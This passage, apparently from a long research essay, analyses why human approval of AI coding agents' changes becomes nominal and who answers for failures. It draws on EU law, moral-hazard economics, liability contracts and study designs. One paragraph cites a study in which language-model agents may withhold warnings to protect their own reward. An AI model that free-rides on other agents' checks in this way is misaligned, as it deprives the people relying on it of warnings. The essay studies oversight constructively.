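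Kasneci and Kasneci suggest how a firm could find out whether its oversight is fictional. It could plant errors among the decisions, count how many the reviewers catch, and record how long they spend on each case. They warn against relying on approval rates, because reviewers who approve almost everything may be careless or may be supervising an excellent system. Green cites official European and British guidance that overlooks this, warning that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. A firm could satisfy such a rule by encouraging its reviewers to reject good decisions.

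### What European law rewards

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. A lender that relies on contract or consent must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

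If a member of staff takes part in every decision, the lender can argue that the GDPR's protection does not apply. Green says that the wording may therefore reward firms for adding a person who only rubber-stamps decisions. Wilson and colleagues fear that people will know little about decisions that fall outside this protection because a human was involved.

Having staff nominally approve every decision may also waste their time. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a day and has ten hours of staff time for review. If staff must approve every decision, each application gets 36 seconds. If the lender openly automates the decisions and 20 applicants contest theirs, staff can spend half an hour on each of the 20. The drawback, as Green points out, is that applicants have to know they can contest a decision, and have to do so after it has harmed them. Some of the other 980 may have had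 equally good grounds for complaint.

Having a person nominally approve automated decisions is not a safe way to avoid Article 22. European regulators say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and Britain's regulator says the same of decisions that someone has merely "rubber-stamped". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that automatically producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on the score. Having a clerk at the lender approve the result would not change that. Whether a company benefits from adding a nominal human therefore depends largely on whether regulators look closely enough to notice.

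Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes a different approach. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor its operation
- stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much
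- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

For most high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 also sets no minimum time for review, so a provider could supply a clear display and a stop button to an employer whose staff have six minutes per case. A regulator might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, but Wilson and colleagues say the legal meaning of the oversight requirement is not yet clear. Until it is, employers and their advisers will have considerable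 influence over what counts as effective, as employers did with discrimination.

Neither law is likely to require Larkfield's approval rule, because changing payroll code is not a decision about a particular person, and a coding agent is not obviously a high-risk system. The firm more likely logs names because of its customers and auditors.

### Three objections

Designers may sincerely believe that review works, which is an objection to the claim that anyone could have foreseen the result. Meyer and Rowan partly support this objection, saying that the confidence and good faith in a decoupled organisation are "in no way fraudulent" and may help people do their best. Albiston and colleagues also report research finding that many compliance problems arise because developers don't know or don't understand their obligations.

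Larkfield's managers may once have been right to believe that they could meet both goals. When the agents produced only 100 changes a day, approvers had time to understand each one. The belief became unreasonable only as the volume grew, and only if someone knew how long it took to understand a change. But a competent manager could have found that out by asking the approvers. If Larkfield avoided asking, as Meyer and Rowan would predict, the managers' sincerity is a weak excuse.

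Another objection is that designers may provide individual approval only because the law requires it. Canada, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses automation for decisions with a high social impact. But such laws don't require an agency to buy software that makes more decisions than its staff can review. The objection is much stronger when the agency must also deal with everyone who applies, as a benefits office does. Its managers then don't choose how many decisions to make or whether a human approves them, and they may not choose the number of staff either. The goals still conflict, but the legislators who set the duties and the budget are responsible for that.

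A signature might also deter carelessness even when the review is brief. If so, the lack of time doesn't show that the approval is an empty ritual. An approver who expects questions later may spend her six minutes looking first at anything that affects wages, and the engineers who configure the agents may take more care because a colleague has to sign. Meyer and Rowan observe something similar in organisations full of ceremony, where people who have publicly committed to the official structure work informally to keep things running.

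That is a real benefit, but fear of blame can improve only what the approver controls. It may make her more attentive, but it can't give her the 30 minutes she needs to understand a change when she has only six. Her only safe response is to refuse to sign such changes. If Larkfield lets her refuse, her signature will again show that she understood the change, and the firm will release fewer changes. If it doesn't, she will be blamed for changes she could neither understand nor stop.

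## The argument from organisational incentives

The argument from design goals assumes that Larkfield wants its approvals to make outsiders accept its changes. The argument from incentives requires only that closing the accountability gap would cost the people who could close it more than they lose by leaving it open. The gap then persists even if nobody aims at it or at the appearance of human control. Larkfield's directors may regret that nobody can answer for the overtime change and still decide not to hire 40 more approvers. Their customers may never have heard of the approval rule.

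### What a review is worth, and to whom

Suppose it costs Larkfield $60 to have an approver spend half an hour understanding a change, and this lowers the chance of a $40,000 loss from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent. The review then saves 0.003 × $40,000, or $120, on average. A firm that bore the whole loss would pay for the review, because it would come out $60 ahead. But if Larkfield's contracts leave it with only 30 per cent of the loss, the review saves it $36 and leaves it $24 worse off.

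In general, suppose that understanding a change costs *c* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* by *p*. A firm that bears a share *s* of the loss gains financially from doing this work only if *s* is greater than *c*/(*pL*). For Larkfield, the break-even share is 60/120, or one half. The firm's share includes all its costs from the failure, including any compensation it pays and the business it loses when customers leave.

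| Situation | Cost of understanding | Average loss avoided | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | $60 | $120 | 50% |
| A tool halves the reading time | $30 | $120 | 25% |
| The possible loss is $100,000 | $60 | $300 | 20% |
| Tests already remove half the risk that a review would remove | $60 | $60 | 100% |

With a 30 per cent share, Larkfield would carry out a review only in the second and third situations. If the incentive argument is right, firms will therefore examine some changes properly, mainly those that cost little to understand or could lose the firm a lot of money.

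Larkfield's ten approvers have time to understand 120 of its 600 daily changes. Understanding the other 480 would cost $28,800 a day and prevent losses averaging $57,600, of which Larkfield would bear $17,280. Leaving them unread therefore saves Larkfield a net $11,520 a day and costs its customers $40,320.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models many firms that each choose how much effort to put into verification, and concludes that they do too little whenever their liability is incomplete. In the Larkfield example, a firm that bears 60 per cent of the loss does review, but only because it must choose between half an hour and nothing. If a second half-hour would cost another $60 and save another $80, it would be worth doing, but the firm would save only $48 of that and would stop after the first. The paper's model also includes a benefit to other firms, which can use the precedents,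 tools and safety knowledge that one firm's checking produces.

Customers could in principle pay Larkfield to review more. Together they would save $84 on each extra review, and Larkfield needs only $24 to make it worthwhile. But if 100 customers share the benefit equally, each saves 84 cents and may hope that the others will pay. Customers would also find it hard to tell whether the approver had done more than glance at the test results.

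### Shared bonuses and unmeasured work

A similar problem arises among employees. Economists call it moral hazard when people take too little care because others bear part of the consequences and can't observe what they do. Holmström (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed groups whose members can free-ride on one another's effort. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on that work, proves the central result in full. If a team can observe only its total output, no rule that divides the whole output among its members will lead them all to make the efficient effort.

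Suppose a product manager, an engineer and an approver share equally whatever a change earns. Each could make a check that costs her $60 in effort and saves the team $120. She would get back only $40, so she doesn't make it. Dividing the earnings differently wouldn't make all three check. Each would have to lose at least $60 if she skipped her own check, and because nobody can tell who skipped, all three would have to lose at least $60 whenever $120 was missing. Their losses would have to total at least $180, but there is only $120 to lose. In this example, an equal split between two people would be just enough to make both check. In Border's proof, it isn't possible even with two people, because at the efficient level the last bit of effort is worth only what it costs.

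Holmström's solution is to give the team an outside owner. If the team misses its target, every member forfeits a bonus worth more than her effort, and the owner keeps the money. He concluded that firms in which ownership is partly separate from labour have an advantage over partnerships that divide everything they earn among the partners.

*Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that this solution doesn't generally work for people who dislike risk. It finds that, among contracts that do share out the whole output, a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone except one member after a bad result, works in the widest range of cases. Larkfield does the opposite if it dismisses the approver and spares everybody else. If the product manager and the engineer expect this, they have little reason to check anything.

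AI agents might have the same problem, since a check by one agent often benefits another. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) studies this with a game played by 18 language models. An agent can protect its own reward, or give up some of it to uncover a hidden hazard in another agent's case and post an anonymous warning.

Rewards can also distort the work of a single employee. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers people who divide their attention between tasks, some easier to measure than others. If a factory pays by the piece, workers may produce more at the expense of quality. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. A fixed wage can therefore be best even when the employer can measure output well. Larkfield can easily count how many changes an approver signs in an hour, but not how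 many she understood.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the example of Wells Fargo, an American bank that measured its branch managers' sales daily. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. Holmström also thinks that pressure on BP's exploration arm to be more aggressive probably contributed to the Gulf oil spill. Successful exploration is easy to see, while a slight delay in repairing a backup system appears to carry little risk. Similarly, failing to read a change that has already passed its tests can appear to carry little risk.

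Wells Fargo lost heavily because of its own bonuses, so a gap can persist even when closing it would benefit the firm. At Larkfield, the manager who allows six minutes for a change may receive a bonus for releases, while any compensation comes out of another department's budget. The manager's incentive to close the gap then depends on the manager's own share of the loss, which could be zero.

Holmström proposes weakening the reward for the task that is easy to measure, so that the employee gives up less by spending time on the other one. If the two tasks compete directly for her time and the employer can't measure the second at all, the employer should pay no bonus for the first. She may still do both, since his model allows for people who do some work willingly. Holmström and Milgrom also find that each task should be the responsibility of one person, and that tasks that are easy to measure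 should be in a different job from those that are hard to measure. Larkfield could apply this by paying its approvers a fixed wage and judging only the people who configure the agents on output.

These models show how an employer can get what it wants from its staff. If Larkfield bears only 30 per cent of the losses, it may want six-minute approvals, in which case its bonuses are producing the behaviour it wants.

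### Blame avoidance and accountability sinks

Public officials seldom lose money when a programme fails, but they can lose their jobs or reputations. In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood describes three kinds of strategy they use to avoid blame. They can influence how the public sees a failure, for example by spinning the story or keeping a low profile. They can arrange formal responsibilities so that blame falls on someone else. Or they can choose policies and procedures that leave them little discretion, and so little to be blamed for. Larkfield's managers might issue a reassuring statement, put the approver's name on every change, or adopt a rule requiring her to approve any change that passes the tests.

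Hood doesn't regard all of this as harmful. According to his publisher, Princeton University Press, he argues that blaming can help to pin down responsibility. If the product manager and the engineer each tried to prove to a court that the other had caused the overtime error, the court would learn a good deal about how Larkfield works.

Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish blame avoidance that anticipates a failure from blame avoidance that reacts to one. Only the first can explain why a gap existed when the harm occurred. If Larkfield first thought of blaming the approver after the night staff complained, its desire to avoid blame explains her dismissal but not the approval rule. It is also unclear how well these strategies work. The school exam failures in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002 gave some reason to doubt that delegating a service protects the minister in charge.

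The former investment bank analyst Dan Davies introduced the term "accountability sink" in his book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). In a passage quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, he says that a sink has to keep the feedback of people affected by a decision from changing how the system operates. The article gives the example of a hotel company that cuts its cleaning staff to improve its accounts. A guest arrives to find that her room isn't ready, and the clerk can offer her a voucher but can't pass her complaint to the executive who made the cut.

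Larkfield's help desk could become an accountability sink. Suppose a night worker complains to her employer about her pay, and the employer contacts the help desk, which is 200 queries behind. The clerk who eventually answers can correct her pay but can't give the approvers more time. Larkfield may pay for the mistake, but the manager who set the six minutes, and who could prevent the next mistake, hears only that releases are on schedule.

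Davies doesn't explain accountability sinks purely by incentives. *The Unaccountability Machine*, New Books Network's introduction to an interview with him, quotes him as saying that a system isn't conscious "and so does not have incentives", though it responds to stimuli in consistent ways. Nehrlich (2024) takes the book's main idea to be Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. A link may be missing because nobody thought of creating it. Incentives explain the gap better once managers know the link is missing and leave it that way to save money.

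Organisations can protect people from blame without creating an accountability sink. Software companies often hold "blameless" reviews after a failure, in which engineers describe their mistakes without fear of punishment, and the information reaches people who can change the system. If the firm still has to compensate its customers, it also has a reason to use that information.

### How contracts move the loss

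In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) examined 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers coded the clauses independently and discussed ambiguous ones until they agreed. Treude calls the findings preliminary and doesn't report how often the researchers agreed before discussion.

The documents typically give users rights over the code but make them responsible for checking it. GitHub, for instance, requires users of its Copilot tool to ensure that the tool's suggestions don't break the law or infringe other people's rights. Replit requires users to indemnify it, which means covering any losses it suffers from their use of its platform. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to the amount the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater. A developer who had paid $200 could therefore recover at most $200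 of a $40,000 loss.

Some contract terms give users a reason to take care. OpenAI indemnifies business customers against certain claims about its models' output, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. A supplier could use similar terms to share losses with firms that review changes properly, though it would need a way to verify the reviews.

A reasonable argument for making the user responsible is that Larkfield knows more about its customers' overtime rules than its AI supplier does, and can check the code against them. Treude accepts that the arrangement makes sense when people supervise a tool closely, but finds it less adequate as agents carry out larger changes on their own. Larkfield's own contracts are harder to defend, because they pass most of the loss on to customers who can't inspect the code. Standard terms don't show what large customers negotiate,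 what a court would enforce or why a company chose a clause.

In *Where Accountability Lives*, Sabry Farrag and Youssef Saber compared contracts of this kind with technical documentation. They archived 121 items (107 distinct) about four coding agents: GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The collection includes 18 policy documents from seven providers. For nine steps between assigning a task and deploying the code, they recorded who may act, who does act, who must check, who bears the consequences and what record remains.

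A second coder classified the checking mechanisms without seeing the first coder's answers, and the two coders agreed on 23 of 25 decisions. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance with a maximum of 1, was 0.81 for whether a mechanism forces a check and 0.75 for who performs it. These figures are imprecise because they rest on only 13 and 12 cases. Most of the full comparison had only one coder, and later readers refuted five of the eight original claims that a vendor had not documented something.

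The clearest mismatch is in Cursor's terms, which make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion even though its automatic approval feature can evaluate suggestions instead. Farrag and Saber don't call this a contradiction, because a user who delegates a duty ordinarily remains responsible for it. The problem is that the platform records the same kind of approval whether a person or the software judged the change.

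They found no documented record for any of the four tools showing that a user had carried out the check the terms require. GitHub's audit log shows that someone submitted a review, but not whether the reviewer approved the change or what she examined. The log keeps the entry for 180 days, so a court could not use it seven months later to find out who had endorsed the overtime change.

The absence of such records is weak evidence of motive. A firm has an obvious incentive not to keep them, since proof that nobody read a change would help anyone who sued. But reading code leaves no record by itself, and a compulsory form might show only that someone filled it in. Farrag and Saber also do not claim that the absence of records has harmed anyone, and their documents contain no dispute that depended on it.

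In their view, the accountability gap predates AI agents, because approvals had long recorded little about a reviewer's understanding. The only thing they consider new is a product that both judges the particular change and approves it. This fits the incentive argument, which would apply equally to a firm of human programmers, though agents increase the number of changes on which Larkfield can save $24.

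### Laws that change who pays

Legislators can raise a firm's share of the loss by removing its defences, overriding its contracts or making its fault easier to prove. California and the European Union have each tried some of these.

| Law | Status | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A defendant can't argue that AI caused the harm autonomously |
| The EU's new Product Liability Directive | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers of defective software are liable without proof of fault |
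| The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn by the European Commission in 2025 | Would have made fault-based claims about AI easier to prove |

AB 316 applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system. It would stop Larkfield from telling a court that the coding agent had acted by itself. Larkfield could still dispute that the change caused the loss, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or argue that someone else was at fault. The law doesn't address clauses that limit compensation between businesses. The law's effect on Larkfield's share depends on how often the defence would have succeeded, which is unclear. If the share rose from 30 to 40 per cent, the review would save Larkfield $48, which is still less than its $60 cost.

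The Product Liability Directive is much stronger for the harms it covers. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract, so a company whose software controls insulin pumps would have to compensate injured patients whatever its terms said.

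But the directive covers death, injury, and damage to certain property and data, and only individuals can claim under it. It doesn't cover purely financial losses such as missing wages, so it would leave Larkfield's incentives almost unchanged. A firm that makes both payroll and medical software might sensibly review the medical software and neglect the payroll software.

The AI Liability Directive would have helped people who had to prove fault under national law. In certain circumstances, courts would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did, and could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but abandoned it because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive covered only claims outside contract, so it would not have applied to Larkfield's contracts with its customers. The night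 staff might have used it against Larkfield directly, if their national law allowed such a claim for lost pay.

### Heavy liability, public agencies and architecture

Accountability gaps also occur where liability is heavy. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline is liable for a passenger's death on an international flight up to a fixed sum, even if it did nothing wrong. Yet American news reports on Air France Flight 447 concentrated on the pilots. Liability gives an airline a reason to prevent crashes and pay compensation, but not necessarily to establish what its supplier, managers and pilots each contributed to a crash. A firm may even pay more to settle a claim quietly.

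This objection also affects the calculation for Larkfield. A firm that bears the whole loss will pay to reduce errors, but it has no separate reason to pay for someone to understand each change. Suppose an automated test costs $5 per change and removes the same 0.3 percentage points of risk as a review. The fully liable firm buys the test and gains $115. If a review would then find almost nothing more, the firm won't spend $60 on it, and nobody will understand the change. Liability can close the gap in this case only if a forum also penalises the firm for failing to give an explanation.

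Accountability gaps also occur in public agencies, which do not seek a profit. Austria's employment service did not need to make money from its algorithm, yet it described the algorithm as a mere second opinion when critics objected. One reply, drawn from Hood's work, is that officials can gain by avoiding blame even when their agency gains nothing. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory easier to overextend, because almost any gap saves somebody money, effort or embarrassment. To explain a particular gap, an investigator has to identify who made the decision and what they would have lost by closing the gap or by leaving it open.

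The effect of an incentive also depends on the system's architecture. Larkfield can blame the approver only because its rule puts a name on each change. The $60 cost depends partly on the architecture too, because it reflects how long the code takes to understand. If people had to understand only a one-page overtime rule, Larkfield might find understanding cheap enough to pay for, even with the same 30 per cent share.

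Karimova and LeMay (2026), in *When no one is responsible*, develop this structural view. They use "accountability decoupling" to mean that responsibility for actions is dispersed and accountability for the consequences becomes unclear. They attribute it to four mechanisms: diffusion of responsibility across an organisation, procedures that shield people, delegation to technology, and fatigue with accountability itself. They advise leaders to map where accountability disappears, interrupt the routines that prevent anyone from assigning responsibility, and reconnect decisions with the people affected. They present this as a synthesis of earlier work and a practical guide for managers, not as a new theory.

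Their advice depends on leaders wanting accountability. Larkfield's directors could map every decision, discover that a release owner would close the gap, and still leave the post empty because her salary would exceed the firm's share of the losses she prevented. Nobody could then answer for the overtime change because of an architecture that the directors kept for financial reasons. This incentive explains much less if the directors never learned that a release owner was possible, or if a customer's contract required individual approval and the directors could not change it.

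## Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

After the overtime error, an investigator could argue convincingly that the approver was careless, that the approval rule left her too little time, that the directors wanted speed and signatures, or that proper reviews weren't rewarded. To find out which explanation is right, the investigator has to change one of these factors, or find a firm where one changed, and see whether anyone can now answer for the firm's failures.

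She also needs to measure the same outcome everywhere. She could ask a panel of outsiders, such as retired judges and auditors, whether anyone suitable could answer for each serious failure in a year, then calculate the share for which the panel finds nobody. Counting failures wouldn't be enough, because better tests can reduce them without closing the accountability gap.

### What each explanation predicts

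The table assumes that Larkfield starts with 600 changes a day, ten approvers and a 30 per cent share of any loss, and each row varies only the item on the left.

| What changes | Component fault | Architecture | Design goals | Organisational incentives | What the result can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone repairs a defective part | Gap closes for good | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap stays, or the repair decays | Architecture, goals and incentives |
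| Volume falls to 100 changes a day | Gap stays | Gap closes | Gap closes until managers speed up again | Gap stays, because managers give approvers other work | Architecture and goals, at first |
| One owner answers for each release | Gap stays, because she relies on the same defective part | Gap closes | Gap closes if customers accept one signature | Owner gets the title but no time or power | Architecture and goals, if customers accept |
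| Larkfield's share of losses rises to 80 per cent | Gap closes if Larkfield repairs the part | Gap closes if Larkfield reorganises | Larkfield adds signatures and the gap stays | Gap closes | Incentives from whichever repair Larkfield makes |
| Human approval stops impressing outsiders | Gap stays | Gap stays while the rule stands | Larkfield drops the approval or makes it genuine | Larkfield reacts only if distrust costs it business | Goals and incentives, if customers leave |

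A fall in volume could help tell the incentive explanation apart from the other two. Romanchuk and Bondar, who offer the architectural explanation, expect approvers to be able to answer for changes again once they have time to understand them. Someone who blames Larkfield's goals expects the same, since the firm has temporarily given up one of those goals. But someone who blames incentives expects reviews to stay short, because reading a change costs Larkfield $60 and saves it $36 whether the agents produce 100 changes a day or 600. The investigator should therefore check whether the approvers kept their six hours a day for reviewing.

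She would learn least from a rise in liability. Larkfield might respond to larger losses by replacing a careless approver, appointing a release owner or paying for more reading, and any of these might close the gap. Incentives would explain why the firm acted, but a successful repair would support whichever explanation implied that repair, so she would learn little without recording what Larkfield changed.

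Romanchuk and Bondar also include pressure for throughput among the conditions of their argument. If the gap closes when managers stop pressing for speed, that result fits both their explanation and the one based on incentives. The two can be tested against each other only if "architecture" means just the connections, checks and approval rules.

### The same technology in different organisations

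If two organisations install the same machine and end up with different people in charge of it, the machine alone can't explain the difference. The best-known comparison of this kind is Barley's *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986). He watched two Massachusetts hospitals introduce identical CT scanners and recorded who made the decisions about running them.

*A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) describes one researcher's findings at two hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban. At Suburban, a radiologist (a doctor who interprets scans) and the technologists who ran the CT scanner began by solving problems together. In the fourth week, five radiologists who had never used a CT scanner began taking turns in the unit. The technologists had to teach them discreetly, and the radiologists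 became anxious and hostile and retreated to their office. The technologists then made the routine decisions alone. At Urban, experienced radiologists gave orders without reasons and often took over the controls. When radiologists without CT experience arrived, they and the technologists began helping each other, and the radiologists stayed in the room.

Suburban's doctors kept their formal authority, while the technologists had most of the knowledge of how to run the scanner. So one group can have authority over a technology that another group understands better, even without AI or a large volume of decisions, and a chart of official roles wouldn't show this.

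The hospitals started from different positions, though. Two of Suburban's four technologists had used a CT scanner before, but none of Urban's eight had. In a simulation by Black and colleagues, people learn by making decisions and the more knowledgeable group makes more of them, so a small initial advantage can grow. This is a problem for any comparison of two firms, since firms with identical goals and incentives might still diverge because of who happened to be on staff in the first month.

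The size of the difference is also in dispute. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, re-analysed Barley's figures under other statistical assumptions, for example by fitting a curve instead of a straight line. He found that the two departments didn't differ in how fast they handed decisions over to technologists, or in how many phases. His result doesn't affect Barley's descriptions of how people treated one another, but it weakens the claim that the same scanner led to different structures. Barley also recorded who made decisions, not who answered for mistakes, so his study can't by itself support any of the four explanations of accountability gaps.

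Comparing departments within one organisation removes some of these differences. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, spent ten months and more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists in three departments of one American hospital. Each department had its own AI tool, one for lung cancer, one for breast cancer and one for estimating the age of children's bones. All three tools used neural networks, had good published results and gave no reasons for their conclusions. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's, which usually differed.

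Only the lung specialists regularly investigated disagreements with the tool, by enlarging the area it had marked, changing the contrast and checking older scans, and they often changed their minds. The breast specialists, who saw over 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on each, mostly dismissed the tool's marks. The bone specialists looked at the same X-ray again and seldom changed their opinion. All of them had opened the tool's result, so a log of clicks would have shown the same conduct in all three departments.

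The breast and lung specialists were both overworked, so time pressure alone probably doesn't explain the breast specialists' behaviour. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest two other factors: whether the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, and how much other material they had for checking it. A lung specialist could scroll through hundreds of image slices, while a bone specialist had one X-ray and a textbook. The three factors varied together, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed. The departments shared an employer and a legal system, so differences in the law are an unlikely cause, but Lebovitz and colleagues left the effect of legal risk to later research.

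The study also doesn't show that anyone lacked the understanding to answer for a decision. A breast specialist who ignored the software had still examined the mammogram and could explain her diagnosis. At Larkfield, by contrast, the software wrote the change and the approver has no earlier opinion of her own.

### Different architectures in one organisation

Larkfield could run a better test by tossing a coin for each release over six months, using individual approvals for heads and a release owner for tails. Staff, customers, contracts and bonuses would be the same in both groups, so a lasting difference in who could answer for failures would probably come from the approval rule.

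A 2026 commentary in AJMC, a health-care journal, describes a similar design in which radiologists read the same cases under different arrangements for using AI. It calls such studies expensive but the best way to compare how radiologists perform. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* sets out three arrangements that a hospital could compare: the AI gathers the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the scan, the radiologist leads while the AI drafts the report, or the AI handles routine cases alone and passes difficult ones to a radiologist. This experiment would show which arrangement produces the fewest errors. To learn about accountability, the hospital would also have to ask who could explain each error and who would face consequences for it.

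Serious failures may be too rare for such a trial. If Larkfield has four a month, six months yield 24, or about 12 under each rule. If nobody can answer for seven of the 12 under individual approval and four of the 12 under release owners, that difference is small enough that chance often produces it. Approvers who know they are being watched may also read more carefully than usual. Because both groups work under the same goals and incentives, the trial cannot show why Larkfield originally had the worse rule, or whether its managers will keep the better one after the researchers leave.

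### Before and after a change in the law

A new law can change what a firm stands to lose without the firm having chosen the change. The EU's new Product Liability Directive allows a useful comparison because it covers injuries but not lost wages. Take a company that makes software for both insulin pumps and payrolls. Suppose its approvers spend 8 minutes on each pump change in the year before the directive applies and 20 in the year after, while their time on each payroll change rises from 7 minutes to 11. Subtracting the 4-minute rise for payroll from the 12-minute rise for pumps gives 8 minutes, which economists call a difference-in-differences estimate of the directive's effect.

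The comparison works only if the pump and payroll figures would have changed in the same way without the law. They might not have if, for example, the company had given its payroll team better agents that year. The EU adopted the directive in 2024, so a cautious company may have changed its pump reviews long before the first measurement. Careful habits may also spread from the pump team to the payroll team, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it was.

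Even a good estimate of the extra minutes would not show whether the approvers spend them filling in forms, or whether the company responded to the law by redesigning its approval process. If it did redesign the process, the 8 minutes are an effect of incentives that worked through architecture. The law may also change the evidence, since a company that expects a court to demand its records has a reason to choose carefully which ones it keeps.

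### Internal documents

None of these comparisons shows what managers knew or wanted, but documents sometimes do. An engineer's emailed warning would prove that someone at Larkfield foresaw the gap. A sales presentation stating that customers like to see a name beside each change would support the argument from design goals. A spreadsheet comparing the cost of 40 more approvers with the firm's share of expected claims would support the argument from incentives, as would a bonus plan that pays managers per release.

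Each of these could have an innocent explanation. The memo about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse showed that someone at the reactor's builder understood the danger, but not that anyone there wanted to leave it uncorrected. An email also records only one person's view, and she may have written it to protect herself later. The internal documents that become public mostly do so through lawsuits and inquiries, so they come disproportionately from disasters. Managers who expect a lawsuit may also avoid writing things down, so it means little if an investigator finds no incriminating memo.

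The dates of messages and decisions can help more than their wording. If the engineer's warning arrived in March and managers lowered the target from six minutes to five in April, they probably didn't want approvals to be a meaningful check, whatever they told the engineer in reply.

### Incentives help choose the architecture

The less of the loss a firm bears, the more reason it has to run many agents, hire few approvers and leave the release owner's post empty. An investigator who compares a firm that bears little of the loss with one that bears most of it will find weak liability and overloaded approvers in the first and neither in the second. She can't tell from these two firms which difference produced the accountability gap.

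Architecture can also change incentives. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 people read about an imaginary lawsuit. An AI system had correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. Some participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, while others read that he had looked at it twice, first without the AI and then with it. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75 per cent of participants blamed him when he had looked once, and 53 per cent when he had looked twice.

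If real juries divided the same way, reading twice would reduce the expected cost of a $1 million claim by $220,000, even though the radiologist made the same mistake in both workflows. The hospital's choice of workflow therefore partly determines how much liability it faces, as does its decision to buy the AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports a similar experiment in which 56.3 per cent of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 72.9 per cent when an AI had flagged the bleeding. These are the reactions of people reading about an invented case, whereas a real jury would hear witnesses and argue about the verdict. But they are enough to show that an investigator can't assume liability stays the same when the architecture changes.

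Suppose she nevertheless found firms of all four types that all had the same rule requiring individual approval. These invented figures show the share of serious failures with no accountable owner.

| | Strong liability | Weak liability |
|---|---|---|
| Low volume | 5% | 10% |
| High volume | 10% | 60% |

Raising the volume adds 5 percentage points where liability is strong and 50 where it is weak. Weakening liability adds 5 points at low volume and 50 at high volume. Firms with both high volume and weak liability would have a share of 15 per cent if the two effects added up, or 20 per cent if each independently doubled the share. The other 40 points or more arise only when both conditions are present, which statisticians call an interaction.

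It is therefore a mistake to ask what percentage of the gap is due to volume and what percentage to liability. The worst firms are 55 points above the best. Reducing the volume alone would remove 50 of those points, or 91 per cent, and strengthening liability alone would also remove 50, so the two percentages add up to 182. We could average each cause's two effects, (5 + 50)/2, and credit each cause with 27.5 points, but this is only a convention, because no firm's share in the table would change by 27.5 points if the firm altered one condition.

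A firm in the worst position can choose whichever remedy is cheaper. A firm with strong liability and high volume gains only 5 points from slowing down, so a study of such firms might correctly find that volume has little effect on them, while a study of firms with weak liability would correctly find a very large effect.

In practice the investigator may find only the 5 per cent and 60 per cent firms, because firms with weak liability choose high volume. To find the other two, she needs cases where someone other than the firm set one of the conditions. A benefits office, for example, can't choose how many people apply. Larkfield may also have signed contracts with different limits on compensation while using the same agents and approvers for every customer. Comparing those contracts would help only with changes made for a single customer.

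### What to measure

Romanchuk and Bondar describe their idea of meaningful verification as "intentionally normative rather than operationalized". They set a standard for holding someone responsible but don't explain how to measure whether a reviewer has met it. Based on their definition of capacity, an investigator could stop a random sample of changes just after approval and ask the approver what went into each one, what it alters and how it could fail. She should write the questions and the pass mark beforehand so that she can't adjust them to suit her theory.

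She would also need the time spent on each change, since an average could hide a few careful reviews among many quick ones. She should record whether approvers opened the primary material, which at Larkfield means the code and the overtime rules, not the test results. Opening a file doesn't prove that an approver read it, but one who never opened the code almost certainly didn't check it.

Planting errors, as Kasneci and Kasneci recommend, measures detection directly. Suppose Larkfield slips 20 known faults into the queue on quiet days and 20 equally difficult ones on busy days, and removes any the approvers miss before they reach customers. If the approvers catch 16 on quiet days and 5 on busy days, workload matters. If they catch 5 on both, the cause is something else, perhaps their training. Larkfield should also count how often the approvers reject sound changes, since an approver who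 rejects everything would catch every planted fault.

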